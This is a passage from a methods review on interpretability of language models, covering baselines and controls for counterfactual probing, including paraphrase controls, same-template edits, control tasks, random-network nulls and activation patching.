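The entry $C_{ij}$ is large and positive when tokens $i$ and $j$ differ from the prompt's average in the same direction. Eliasof summarised the last layer by dividing the average size of the entries linking different answer options by the average size of those within a single option.

For each example, Eliasof compared an edit that changed the meaning, a rewrite that preserved it, and a matched superficial edit. The ratio was lower after the change of meaning than after the superficial edit, which would look like semantic sensitivity if only those two were compared. But the meaning-preserving rewrites also changed the geometry strongly, sometimes more than the changes of meaning did. Eliasof concludes that the comparison doesn't separate meaning from wording. The paper reports this result in a plot and a description without effect sizes, so it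 is evidence that the problem occurs but doesn't show how often.

A tighter version of the test gave a different result. In "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?", Eliasof either changed the first "left" to "right" or renamed Alice and Bob as Clara and David throughout. The prompts in each comparison had the same number of tokens, in total and within each answer option. Reversing the relation changed the late-layer geometry more than renaming did, in 30 sets of prompts for Pythia-2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. Although the prompts were equally long, renaming replaced four words (two in the context and two in the options) and reversal replaced only one. The result is more impressive because the smaller edit had the larger effect.

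However, the measure is biased towards showing a larger change for the reversal. It subtracts the context's covariance with the wrong option from its covariance with the correct one. If these covariances are 0.3 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, the measure is 0.2 while Alice is correct. The reversal makes Bob correct, so the measure would drop to −0.2 even if no hidden state moved. Renaming leaves the correct option in the same place, so the measure would not change in that case. Eliasof acknowledges that the measure includes this switch. A fairer comparison would keep the labels "Alice" and "Bob" fixed in the formula, whichever is correct.

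A measure that ignores wording must also respond to changes in content. Eliasof also tracked how many directions a prompt's hidden states spread over at each layer. Adding longer instructions hardly changed this profile (correlation of 0.999 with the original), but replacing the correct answer with a wrong one hardly changed it either (0.997).

#### Title case against antonyms

Bell's second experiment shows how misleading unmatched edits can be. It used 49 automatically generated pairs from Wikipedia text and measured the KL divergence of GPT-2 Small's next-token probabilities. These are the main types of edit:

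| Edit | Pairs | Mean KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title case | 5 | 2.878 |
| Noun swap | 2 | 0.671 |
| Synonym | 8 | 0.356 |
| Lower case | 16 | 0.227 |
| Antonym | 2 | 0.205 |
| Extra space | 3 | 0.069 |
| Pronoun swap | 2 | 0.055 |
| Number change | 2 | 0.031 |

Putting a text in title case ("The Quick Brown Fox") shifted the output 14 times as much as replacing a word with its antonym, and synonyms also shifted it more than antonyms did. The sample has only two antonym pairs, so the ranking could easily change in a larger one. The edits also differ in size, because title case alters most words while an antonym swap alters one. The table shows that a meaning-preserving edit can have a very large effect, but not whether GPT-2 Small is more sensitive to capitals than to opposites.

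### Are paraphrases harmless?

The main objection to paraphrase baselines is that rewording often changes meaning a little. Yang and colleagues concede that in a clinical text even a small change can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem more or less reliable. Their colourful rewrite of the message about arm pain was so long that the paraphrase needed 142 tokens' worth of changes to match it. Their paraphrase describes the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and has the patient ask whether to "consider this urgent". Neither detail is in the original, and both could affect a triage decision.

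To see what this does to the comparison, suppose that responses to wording and meaning simply add up. Let $s$ be the response to the counterfactual edit's change of wording, $t$ the response to the target property, $s'$ the paraphrase's response to wording, and $m$ its response to accidental changes of meaning. The difference between the two edits is

$$(s + t) - (s' + m) = (t - m) + (s - s')$$

If the paraphrase matches the edit's change in wording, so that $s = s'$, the difference is positive only when $t$ exceeds $m$, which makes the test conservative. A positive result is strong evidence that the model responds to the target property, but a null result can mean either that $t$ is zero or that $m$ is at least as large as $t$. If the paraphrase is too small, $s - s'$ will usually be positive and can produce an apparent effect when $t$ is zero. Both biases are largest for long rewrites.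 In MedPerturb, matched paraphrases flipped 10 percentage points more of the larger model's answers about visits than the uncertain rewrites did, which may mean the paraphrases changed more than the wording.

Paraphrases can even alter the target property. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses fixed rules to swap gender and race words, partly because a language model could introduce demographic changes of its own. A language model that writes paraphrases could do the same, so its paraphrases need the same check by readers as lexical substitutions.

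#### The choice of harmless edit

Even edits that clearly preserve the meaning differ in how much they disturb a model. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) gave ten models maths problems and questions that require combining several documents. They altered each question in five ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Two reworded it, by paraphrase or synonyms, and three changed its presentation, by reordering sentences, changing the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. The researchers then counted how often the model's final answer differed from its answer to the original question.

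To match rewordings and presentation changes for size, they sorted the altered questions into ten bins by edit distance and took equal numbers of each kind from every bin. They did this separately for each of 68 combinations, mostly of model, question set and prompting method. Rewordings changed the answer 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation changes did, and the gap was positive in 64 combinations. The gap stayed between 18.9 and 20.9 points when they matched by shared tokens, similarity of sentence vectors or change in length instead, so edit size, by any of these measures, doesn't explain it.

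A gap this large could change the conclusion of a probing study. Suppose a counterfactual edit changes 25% of answers, rewordings of the same size change 30%, and layout changes of the same size change 10%. The edit has no more effect than the rewordings, but it exceeds the layout changes by 15 points.

The gap may not really be 20 points. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rewordings, and a 7-billion-parameter model judged whether they still had the same answer, while fixed rules produced the presentation changes. Any rewording that changed the answer but got past the judge would widen the gap, because a model should answer a different question differently. The gap was 11.10 points without the Qwen models, and only about 1 point for a new model on the tasks where Zhang and Guo had predicted a positive gap. When a second model re-examined 1,486 of the judge's decisions, agreement was moderate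 (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations. The gap also depended on which model wrote the rewordings. Across eight combinations, the gaps from two Qwen generators had a correlation of 0.79, but those from the smaller Qwen and a model of another family had a correlation of only 0.34.

Other evidence doesn't support always ranking presentation changes as the least disruptive. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates eleven families of meaning-preserving edits, lists quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start or end of a text as the most disruptive kind in practice. These edits are tiny, but those at the start shift the position of every later token. In Bell's data, title case had by far the largest effect, and extra spaces had almost none. The ranking probably depends on the model and the task, so a study has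 to measure it.

The best baseline reproduces the surface change in the counterfactual edit. An edit that replaces a content word needs a baseline that also replaces a content word, because adding a line break would not control for the effect of a new word. Presentation changes are still useful as a second reference, since they show how much of the model's response arises without any new words. Researchers should choose the baselines before looking at the results, because otherwise they can easily find one that the effect exceeds.

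Yang and colleagues suggest testing an edit against a whole distribution of acceptable local edits. For the sentence about the glass, a researcher could collect 19 harmless one-word edits and rank "empty" among them by the size of the shift each produces. If "empty" were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest shift.

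## Same-template non-counterfactuals: holding the sentence frame constant

A model that responds more strongly to "empty" than to "filled" may be responding to any change in what the sentence describes, not to fullness in particular. Same-template non-counterfactuals, such as the sentence about the jar, test for this. If these edits move the hidden states as far as "empty" does, the size of the movement is not evidence that the model responds specifically to fullness.

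Studies of demographic bias often skip this comparison. Yang and colleagues point out that benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias compare prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute, on the tacit assumption that the attribute caused any difference in the outputs. A paraphrase baseline tests part of that assumption, but a good paraphrase keeps the content the same, so it can't show how the model responds to content changes unrelated to the attribute.

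### Three ways to change the content

| Variant | Second sentence | How it differs from the edit to "empty" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another slot changed | The **jar** was full when the guest arrived | Earlier position; a noun instead of an adjective |
| Same slot, another subject | The glass was **clean** when the guest arrived | The sentence no longer says whether the glass is full |
| All slots refilled | The **theatre** was **packed** when the **mayor** arrived | New topic; three changed words instead of one |

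The main problem with "jar" is that it comes earlier in the sentence, which may make the baseline too high under mean pooling. Replacing "guest" with "waiter" may make the baseline too low, because only the representations of the last two tokens can change. Using both gives one control before the counterfactual edit and one after it.

Replacing "full" with "clean" keeps the sentence frame but removes the statement that the glass is full, and a reader might even infer that a clean glass is empty. The control then changes part of the target property and can hide a real effect. A longer frame, such as "The glass was full and clean when the guest arrived", avoids this. The researcher replaces "full" with "empty" for the counterfactual edit and "clean" with "dirty" for the control. Each edit replaces an adjective with its opposite, and both edited sentences still state whether the glass is full.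 Writing half the sentences with "clean and full" balances the positions of the two adjectives.

Even with this design, equal distances show only that a model's response to fullness is no larger than its response to cleanliness. The model may still represent fullness, since the representations of a model that captures both properties perfectly could move equally far for both edits. As with lexical substitutions, projecting the difference vectors onto a fullness direction can reveal a response that distance misses.

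Refilling every slot is a poor baseline for distance. In the word-counting model, changing three words out of eight gives a distance of 0.375, against 0.125 for "empty", so almost any one-word edit would look small by comparison. A refilled sentence is more useful when paired with another, for example by comparing the original's distance from "The theatre was packed when the mayor arrived" with its distance from "The theatre was deserted when the mayor arrived". Both sentences have the same topic and the same number of changed words, and neither repeats "full". If the "packed" sentence is closer on average, the model may be grouping sentences by fullness across topics. However, "packed" may already be closer to "full" than "deserted" is at the input, so the input distances need the same check as for a lexical substitution.

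### Trigger words in counterfactual conditionals

Conditionals such as "If cats were vegetarians" contain trigger words, which can lead a model to favour an answer regardless of the grammar. Li and colleagues tested for this in 2022 with the "In reality" condition, and also included a true premise, "Because cats are carnivores". The table gives the percentage of items in the large synthetic set for which each model preferred "cabbages", or its equivalent, to "fish". A model that follows the text should score high in the counterfactual condition and low in the other two.

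| Model | True premise | Counterfactual premise | Counterfactual premise, then "In reality" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 29.5 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 | 2.5 | 71.3 | 28.0 |
| BERT | 14.3 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| RoBERTa | 26.5 | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| MPNet | 15.6 | 66.9 | 58.1 |

In the first two columns, every model seems to respond to the premise. In the third, only GPT-3's score drops substantially. Three other scores fall by less than 9 points, and BERT's rises. The result is less clear in a small hand-written set, where GPT-3 drops from 68.8% to 56.2% and RoBERTa from 53.1% to 37.5%. The percentages fit 32 items per condition, so these are drops of about four and five items.

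Adding "In reality" also changes the tense of the second sentence, so Li and colleagues ran a more closely controlled test. They compared "If the pets were vegetarians, people would love them" with "Because the pets are vegetarians, people love them". Both continued "In fact, people feed the pets with", and "pets" replaced "cats" so that models couldn't use associations with cats to choose the answer. "Fish" is correct after "if" and "cabbages" after "because". In the large set, GPT-3 preferred the completion corresponding to "fish" for 47.6% of items after "if" and 32.2% after "because". The difference between the two conditions was 9 points for MPNet, under 5 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and zero for BERT.

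Without a premise, GPT-3 preferred "fish" for 73.8% of items. The "if" premise implies that the pets are not vegetarians, yet it lowered that preference by 26 points. This drop is larger than the 15-point gap between "if" and "because", and the word "vegetarians" probably caused much of it.

Follow-up tests on GPT-3 also found strong effects of individual words. On a subset of items with no strong default, GPT-3 preferred "fish" 34.8% of the time after "If the pet had loved vegetables" and 27.3% after the "because" version. Adding "rather than meat" raised these figures to 48.5% and 47.0%, although the correct answers stayed the same. Moving "meat" earlier, with "instead of meat", lowered them to 28.5% and 33.8%, so the "because" version now had the higher figure. The function word "would" also had an effect. Replacing "people feed" with "people would feed", which keeps the second sentence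 in the imagined world, correctly lowered the preference for "fish" to 14.0%.

A study of hidden states can use the same design by comparing the "if" and "because" versions at the shared words of the second sentence.

Comparisons between conditions also need to account for each item's default preference. Li and colleagues found that an item's preference without a premise correlated strongly with its preference after the counterfactual premise (coefficients from 0.61 to 0.91). They interpret this as a sign that real-world knowledge helps models handle counterfactuals. But as they describe the calculation, both measures take the difference between the two answers in the same order, so the correlation could mean only that a frame that favours "cabbages" without the premise still favours it with the premise. Subtracting each item's default preference before comparing conditions would remove this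 carried-over preference.

#### Clue phrases in real reviews

Researchers who collect counterfactual statements from real text usually search for phrases such as "I wish". If they then compare the results with ordinary sentences, a classifier can succeed by detecting the phrase. *I Wish I Would Have Loved This One, But I Didn't* (O'Neill, Rozenshtein et al., 2021) presents a dataset of Amazon product reviews that avoids this. Each of its 5,023 English sentences contains exactly one of 29 clue phrases. Professional linguists labeled 954 of them as counterfactual and 4,069 as not. An invented example of the second group would be "I wish the seller good luck". The presence of a clue phrase therefore can't distinguish the groups, although some phrases are better clues than others.

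An extended version of the dataset loses this property. O'Neill and colleagues added 4,977 sentences without a clue phrase, of which only 76 were counterfactual. In the combined set, about 19% of sentences with a clue phrase are counterfactual, against 1.5% of those without, so detecting the phrase again helps identify counterfactuals. They report that classifiers built on models such as BERT were robust to how the sentences were selected, unlike classifiers that only count words. The reviews share clue phrases but not sentence frames, so they are better for checking what a classifier has learned than for comparing distances.

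### A full set of matched transformations

In *Before the Choice*, Sion asked whether a model's hidden state just before an answer contains information about the option it is about to reject. Each problem is a list of rules in which action A or B leads through a chain of arbitrarily named states to a reward. The property of interest is which states lie on the path that the model doesn't take. These are the seven transformations:

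| Transformation | What it changes | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming | The names of the states | Test generalisation to new names |
| Letter swap | Which action is A and which is B | Control for a preference for one letter |
| Rule shuffle | The order of the rules | Control for dependence on order |
| Reward decoy | Misleading rewards in the text | Explore sensitivity to irrelevant rewards |
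| Unchosen branch | The path not taken, with the best action unchanged | Main test |
| Chosen branch | The path taken | Measure information about that path separately |
| State exchange | Which states appear where | Analyse the effect of the states' identity and presence |

For the main test, Sion trained a probe on Gemma-4-31B-it, which had first solved enough of the problems to qualify. The probe had to pick from six candidates the second state on the unchosen path, and it succeeded only if it was right for both members of a pair. On 293 new pairs, it succeeded 2.0% of the time, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A simple baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no hidden states, succeeded 19.5% of the time. On the state exchanges, the probe scored 0.7% and the baseline 23.4%. A separate probe for the chosen branch reached 11.9%. Sion later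 found that the type of probe used in the main test couldn't reliably recover even names printed in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about what Gemma represents.

Several controls produced no result. Sion had planned to test generalisation to renamed and shuffled problems only if the main test succeeded, which it didn't. The decoy problems had seven or ten candidate states, but the probe could handle only six. A pilot run of every control through the whole analysis would catch this kind of mismatch before the main experiment.

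#### When the frame gives the answer away

A fixed frame can also contain shortcuts to the target property. Sion's original target was the last state on the unchosen path. In all 300 pilot problems, that state had the smallest reward in the text, so a program could find it by picking the smallest number. The replacement target, the second state on that path, had another shortcut. Only two states ever appeared in second place, so the one on the unchosen path could be found by ruling out the one on the chosen path. On the development problems, a control that used this elimination was right on both members of 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for an improved probe that looked for the unchosen state directly.

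Sion then redesigned the problems so that the unchosen branch split into two chains of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Swapping the two kept the chosen path, the names and the number of times each name appeared. In one condition, the swapped rules came after the text positions from which the probe took its vectors for the candidates. Those vectors were therefore identical in both versions, so the probe could tell the versions apart only by using the hidden state before the answer. Its accuracy was 52.1%, against 50% by chance (p = 0.18), although it had passed two checks on information about the chosen path. When the swapped rules came earlier, so that the candidates' vectors could change, accuracy was 70.3%. This gap fits the concern about the position of "jar", but it is only suggestive because the two conditions used somewhat different problems and the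 analysis was exploratory.

Matched pairs can also make the chance level misleading. If the correct answer switches between the two members of a pair, independent guesses are both right a quarter of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers, in a random order, is right on both or wrong on both, so it succeeds on half the pairs. In Sion's simulation of this case, a test against 25% produced a false positive every time. The revised test compared accuracy on individual problems with a chance level of 50% and treated each group of related problems as one unit.

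#### Keeping related sentences together

Sion also split the data by family, keeping each base problem and its 15 variants together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe could have succeeded by memorizing a near-copy of a test problem. This was a real risk, because probes for other states on the paths were right 80% to 93% of the time on families they had trained on, but only 24% to 31% on new ones.

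Researchers studying the glass sentence should therefore keep the original, its counterfactual edit and all its controls on the same side of the split. This matters whenever they fit anything to the data, such as a fullness direction, or use the data to choose a layer.

### Sister terms

A sister term is another member of the same category, as "crow" is to "raven" or "jar" is to "glass". Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, used sister terms to test whether BERT distinguishes true category statements from sentences that merely contain similar nouns. They wrote five sentence patterns and filled each with three kinds of noun pair:

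- True category: "I like ravens and other animals"
- Wrong category at the same level of generality: "I like ravens and other people"
- Sister term: "I like ravens and other crows"

Each of the three kinds of noun pair had 3,425 sentences. For every sentence, the researchers recorded BERT's 144 attention weights from the first noun to the second. These weights determine how much information one token takes from another. A linear classifier used them to identify the kind of noun pair. It was right 75% of the time when choosing among all three kinds, compared with 33% for guessing. In two-way comparisons, it distinguished true categories from wrong ones with 88% accuracy and from sister terms with 84%.

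The second comparison matters most. Ravens are about as similar to crows as to birds, so a classifier that relied only on similarity should do poorly on it. Regneri and colleagues conclude that BERT's attention reflects more than similarity. They acknowledge the objection that the classifier may only separate sensible sentences from absurd ones. They answer that the two kinds of false sentence are about equally odd, yet the classifier told them apart with 85% accuracy.

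A classifier could still separate all three kinds using only similarity and generality, without any information about whether a raven is an animal. The wrong categories are as general as the true ones but usually less similar to the first noun, while the sister terms are as similar to it but less general. "Ravens are mammals" would be a harder control because it is false even though "mammals" is both general and fairly similar to "ravens". Regneri and colleagues also don't report keeping the five sentences for each noun pair in the same split, so the classifier may have been trained on some of the noun pairs it was tested on.

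The "jar" variant has the same limitation as the sister terms. It controls for replacing a concrete noun ("glass") with a similar one, but not for replacing a state with its opposite, as with "full" and "empty". Changing "clean" to "dirty" matches that relation more closely.

### When the result belongs to the template

All comparisons within one frame share whatever is peculiar about that frame. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found an effect that may come from such a peculiarity. They inserted racial adjectives into templates such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", and had models classify the sentences as negative, neutral or positive. For each of six racial groups, they computed the false positive rate (FPR), here the share of positive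 or neutral sentences that a model wrongly called negative, and compared it with the average over the groups:

$$d(\text{group}) = \text{FPR}(\text{group}) - \overline{\text{FPR}}$$

On templates based on Amazon reviews, most models labeled sentences about white people negative significantly more often than average. All of them also mislabeled those sentences as positive less often than average. Taken literally, the results suggest that the models are biased against white people.

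Kohankhaki and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on markedness. Writers in English tend to mention race when a person is not white and leave it out otherwise. "White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and a model may respond to the unusual wording instead of the race. The pattern also appeared in two other sets of templates, though less consistently. In the 2024 version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, it appeared again when the researchers prompted models without first training them for the task. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of that training, but this result doesn't test the markedness explanation, which the researchers present as a conjecture.

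Same-template non-counterfactuals could test whether the effect comes from race or from mentioning a detail that writers normally leave out. "A cartoonist" would show how the model treats the usual wording, and "a left-handed cartoonist" would show the effect of adding an unusual detail. If "left-handed" raised the negative rate as much as "white" did, race would be a poor explanation for the increase. The 2024 version mentions a related suggestion from the developers of GPT-3 that their results for people of unspecified race might better represent the model's sentiment towards white people.

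The evidence that the problem is smaller in newer models is mixed. In the 2024 version, the difference in false negative labels between the most and least affected groups averaged 0.207 for Llama-2-13B and 0.020 for Llama-3-8B. But on the Amazon templates, Llama-3 and Mistral were among the models least likely to give sentences about white people a wrongly positive label, compared with the other groups.

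The glass sentence can have the same weakness, since some words fit a frame better than others. A word's surprisal, $-\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding text})$, can measure this fit. If the model gives "empty" a probability of 0.04 after "The glass was" and "dirty" a probability of 0.01, the surprisals are 3.2 and 4.6 with natural logarithms. The model might then respond more strongly to "dirty" only because the word is less expected. Choosing controls with a similar surprisal to the counterfactual word reduces this problem.

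### Several templates, with whole ones held out

An effect measured in one frame may not appear in another with the same meaning. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* tests this for bias measurements by manually rewording existing templates without changing their meaning, and concludes that the measurements are unreliable. A study of fullness could add "Someone had left a full glass by the door" and "By the time the guest arrived, the glass was full" to the original frame. Replacing "guest" with "visitor" would not create a new template, because the structure and the position of "full" stay the same.

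Every template should appear with both values of the target property, because a probe can otherwise respond to the template instead of the property. Earlier studies trained probes to detect "evaluation awareness", a model's internal representation of whether someone is testing it, but their test prompts mostly came from benchmarks, which have a distinctive layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied the layout separately from the context and found that the probes mostly responded to the layout and failed to generalise across free-form prompts. In the glass example, the same confound would arise from using the first frame for every full glass and the second for every empty one.

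The researcher then holds out one template at a time:

1. Choose the layer, the pooling method and any threshold using all the other templates, and estimate the fullness direction from them too.
2. Measure the counterfactual edit and every control in the template left out.
3. Repeat until each template has been the one left out, and report the results separately for each.

This test is stricter than Sion's split by family, which tests new problems in the same format. Regneri and colleagues could have applied it to their five patterns by training the classifier on four and testing it on the fifth, ideally with new nouns. Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, also often uses inputs from a single template and needs the same check.

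Adding sentences to the same few templates doesn't replace adding templates. Suppose the true effect varies between templates with standard deviation $\tau$, and between sentences within a template with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $K$ templates and $n$ sentences in each, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.02 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, five templates with 200 sentences each give a standard error of 0.0091. Doubling the number of sentences per template only reduces it to 0.0090. Spreading the original 1,000 sentences over ten templates reduces it to 0.0065.

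The average can still hide an important difference between frames. If the effect is large whenever "full" follows "was" but absent in "a full glass", the model may represent fullness only when the sentence asserts it, or the measurement may depend on the adjective's position. Adding "The full glass was by the door" and "By the door, the glass was full" would help separate these explanations, because the first puts the adjective near the start, before the noun, and the second puts the assertion at the end. Until such a test settles the question, the researcher can claim the effect only for the frames in which it appeared.

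## Controls for trained probes and activation interventions

A distance can be computed directly from two hidden states, but many studies use a probe or an intervention. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, and it can learn to detect the words "full" and "empty" instead of the state of the glass. An intervention alters the hidden states to measure the effect on the output, but it can change the output just by disrupting the model.

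### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorise. Their control task keeps the sentences but gives each distinct word a random label. If the real task is to label parts of speech, "glass" might become a verb and "arrived" a pronoun wherever they occur. Because these labels have no linguistic content, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They define selectivity as

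$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a probe for fullness scores 95%, and a probe of the same design scores 90% on random labels. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, is only 5 points, so the 95% is weak evidence about the model. A simpler probe that scores 92% on fullness and 60% on random labels would be better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang prefer linear probes for this reason.

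A control task needs many different words. If every sentence contains either "full" or "empty", the only random labelings that use both labels are the real one and the same one with the labels swapped. A probe would learn either equally well, so selectivity would be zero whatever the model represents. The training words also have to recur in the test data, because no probe can guess the random labels of new words. If the test set has only new words, the control score is at chance and adds no information. But memorising words can't help on the real task then either, just as holding out whole templates stops a probe from relying on a familiar frame.

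### Wrong word forms and mismatched labels

Probing for relations between words is open to another shortcut, because some pairs of words often occur together in the training data. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, designed two controls for this. They ranked the 144 attention heads (the units that compute attention weights) in each of BERT and RoBERTa by how well each head identifies grammatical relations, without training a classifier. Given one word of a related pair, a head succeeds if the other word is among its top three candidates.

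1. Score every head on correctly labeled sentences, such as one in which "members" is the subject of "introduced".
2. For Random-Word-Substitution, change one of the two words to another part of speech, such as "introduced" to "introduction". Confirm with a grammar checker that the sentence is now ungrammatical, and score the heads on the same pair.
3. For Random-Label-Matching, leave the sentence intact but label two unrelated words as the pair, and score the heads again.
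4. Lower the ranking of heads that score well on the controls.

Ma and colleagues tested the five top-ranked heads under four scoring methods. Applying both controls hardly changed accuracy on ordinary text. On word pairs that rarely occur together, accuracy rose by an average of 9.17 points for BERT and 4.07 for RoBERTa, although one scoring method accounted for half of BERT's gain. The rankings also became more stable across sets of sentences that differed in length, number of clauses or distance between the two words. Rank correlations between these sets were 0.22 to 0.38 without controls, 0.51 to 0.60 with Hewitt and Liang's control task, and 0.75 to 0.96 with the two new controls.

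The top heads also picked out the control pairs about 12 points less often, but the procedure partly guarantees this by demoting heads that pick them out. Random-Word-Substitution also assumes that a head encoding syntax should stop linking two words once the grammar breaks. This is debatable, because a person who reads "members introduction legislation" can still guess who introduced it. Under one scoring method, BERT's top heads still linked the pair in 53% of the ungrammatical sentences after both controls, compared with 55% of the correct ones.

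A study of fullness can use the idea behind Random-Label-Matching by adding a second container to a sentence, as in "The glass was empty when the guest lifted the full jug". A probe that only detects the word "full" will classify the glass as full.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have similar problems.

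The paper's simplest example is an untrained BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the hidden states over tokens, and found the main directions of variation in each layer. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected), and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe may have succeeded simply because even random layers preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, and "wonderful" occurs more often in positive reviews. If the model had been trained, a reader might have taken the same results to show where BERT represents sentiment.

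The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, as in the permutation test for random pairs, but here $k$ is the number of random networks on which the probe is at least as accurate as on the trained model. If $k$ is 3 and $B$ is 100, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any $B$, but 20 networks can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048.

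The paper applies this test with 100 random networks to three probing tasks:

| Task | Model | Result against random networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer significantly better, though all beat guessing by a wide margin |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | The final layers significantly better |

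The sentiment result may understate what BERT has learned. Each probe had 900 training sentences and 768 input dimensions, so it could easily overfit, which would make the difference between trained and random layers harder to detect. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the input vectors and survives the random layers, so the second test measures what training adds beyond this. Its result does not mean that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech.

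Which weights to randomise depends on the question. In the place-name test, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained input vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% after they passed through the random layers. For the glass sentence, if a researcher randomises everything, including the input vectors, "empty" will on average be no farther from "full" than "filled" is. A trained model could beat this null just because its input vectors place "filled" closer to "full" than "empty" is. Keeping the trained input vectors and randomising only the layers tests whether the layers add anything.

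The paper also lists random rotations of the hidden states as a null that takes little compute, but they are useless for most measures in counterfactual probing. A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it leaves cosine and Euclidean distances unchanged, and a linear probe can rotate its weights to match. Apart from rounding, every null score would equal the observed one, and the p-value would be 1.

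### Patching from each kind of control sentence

Even a probe that passes these tests may detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, activation patching copies a hidden state from a run on one sentence into a run on another, then lets the model compute the rest. Each baseline for distances can be adapted to patching, because any control sentence can supply the copied state.

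For example, take "The glass was full, so the guest began to", and let the score be the log-probability of "drink" minus that of "pour". Suppose the score is 2.0 for this sentence and −1.5 with "empty" in place of "full", a total shift of 3.5. The researcher copies the hidden state of "so" at a middle layer from five other runs. The scores are invented:

| Source of the copied state | Baseline | Score after patching | Share of the total shift |
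| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same sentence, run again | Identical pair | 2.0 | 0% |
| An unrelated sentence with the same number of tokens | Random pair | 0.9 | 31% |
| The glass was **filled**, so … | Lexical substitution | 1.8 | 6% |
| The **jar** was full, so … | Same-template non-counterfactual | 1.7 | 9% |
| The glass was **empty**, so … | Counterfactual pair | −1.0 | 86% |

Patching a run with itself should change nothing beyond rounding, so a larger effect usually means an error in the patching code. Patching from the unrelated sentence measures general disruption, which can be large. If the model has no default preference between "drink" and "pour", a patch that only destroys its information about the glass would bring the score to 0, which is 57% of the total shift. In this case, only a score below 0 is evidence that the patch transferred emptiness.

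Some patches trivially reproduce the whole shift. If "full" and "empty" are single tokens, copying the input vector of "empty" into the position of "full" is exactly the same computation as running the edited sentence. The patch becomes informative at later layers or later words, where the result depends on what the model has already computed.

#### The three-name sentences

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their reference sentences used the same template with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These sentences still need a name at the end, but no name occurs twice, so they no longer single out one person as the recipient.

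To test an attention head, they replaced its output with its average over the reference sentences. If the model's preference for "Mary" weakened, the head's output had carried information that the average lacked. Replacing the output with zeros, or with the output for unrelated text, would have been a poorer test because it would also remove the information that a name should come next. Heads that only help the model recognise the sentence frame would then look important.

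The reference sentences change both the names and the pattern of repetition. Patching from "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" would separate the two, because it changes only the names. If this patch left the preference for "Mary" intact and the three-name patch weakened it, the head would probably carry information about the pattern rather than the names.

### Random directions

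Other interventions change a hidden state only along certain directions, usually ones found with a probe. The usual control makes the same change along an equal number of random directions.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* used this control to test how BERT chooses between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy". The researchers changed the missing verb's hidden state along eight directions so that it encoded a position inside the clause "that the officers love". If BERT uses this information, it should favour "are" more often. Intervening in the middle layers raised the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points. Using ten random sets of eight directions instead produced very small changes that didn't match the predictions.

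They also tested sentences in which the clause boundary should not affect the answer, such as "The skater that the officer loves is happy", where both nouns are singular. The intervention had no significant effect on these. Like same-template non-counterfactuals, such sentences would reveal an intervention that disrupts verb choice in general.

Random directions had larger effects in smaller versions of BERT. Eight directions are about 1% of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base but 6% of the 128 in the smallest version. In the smallest version, no layer showed the predicted effect beyond the effect of random directions.

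#### When the random baseline is always near zero

The control can also be too weak to be useful. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its examples replaced a noun phrase with a more specific, more general or unrelated one. "She ate no apples" follows from "She ate no fruit", but "She ate apples" doesn't follow from "She ate fruit". The correct answer depends on only two features: the relation between the two phrases, and whether the context reverses the direction of inference, as "no" does.

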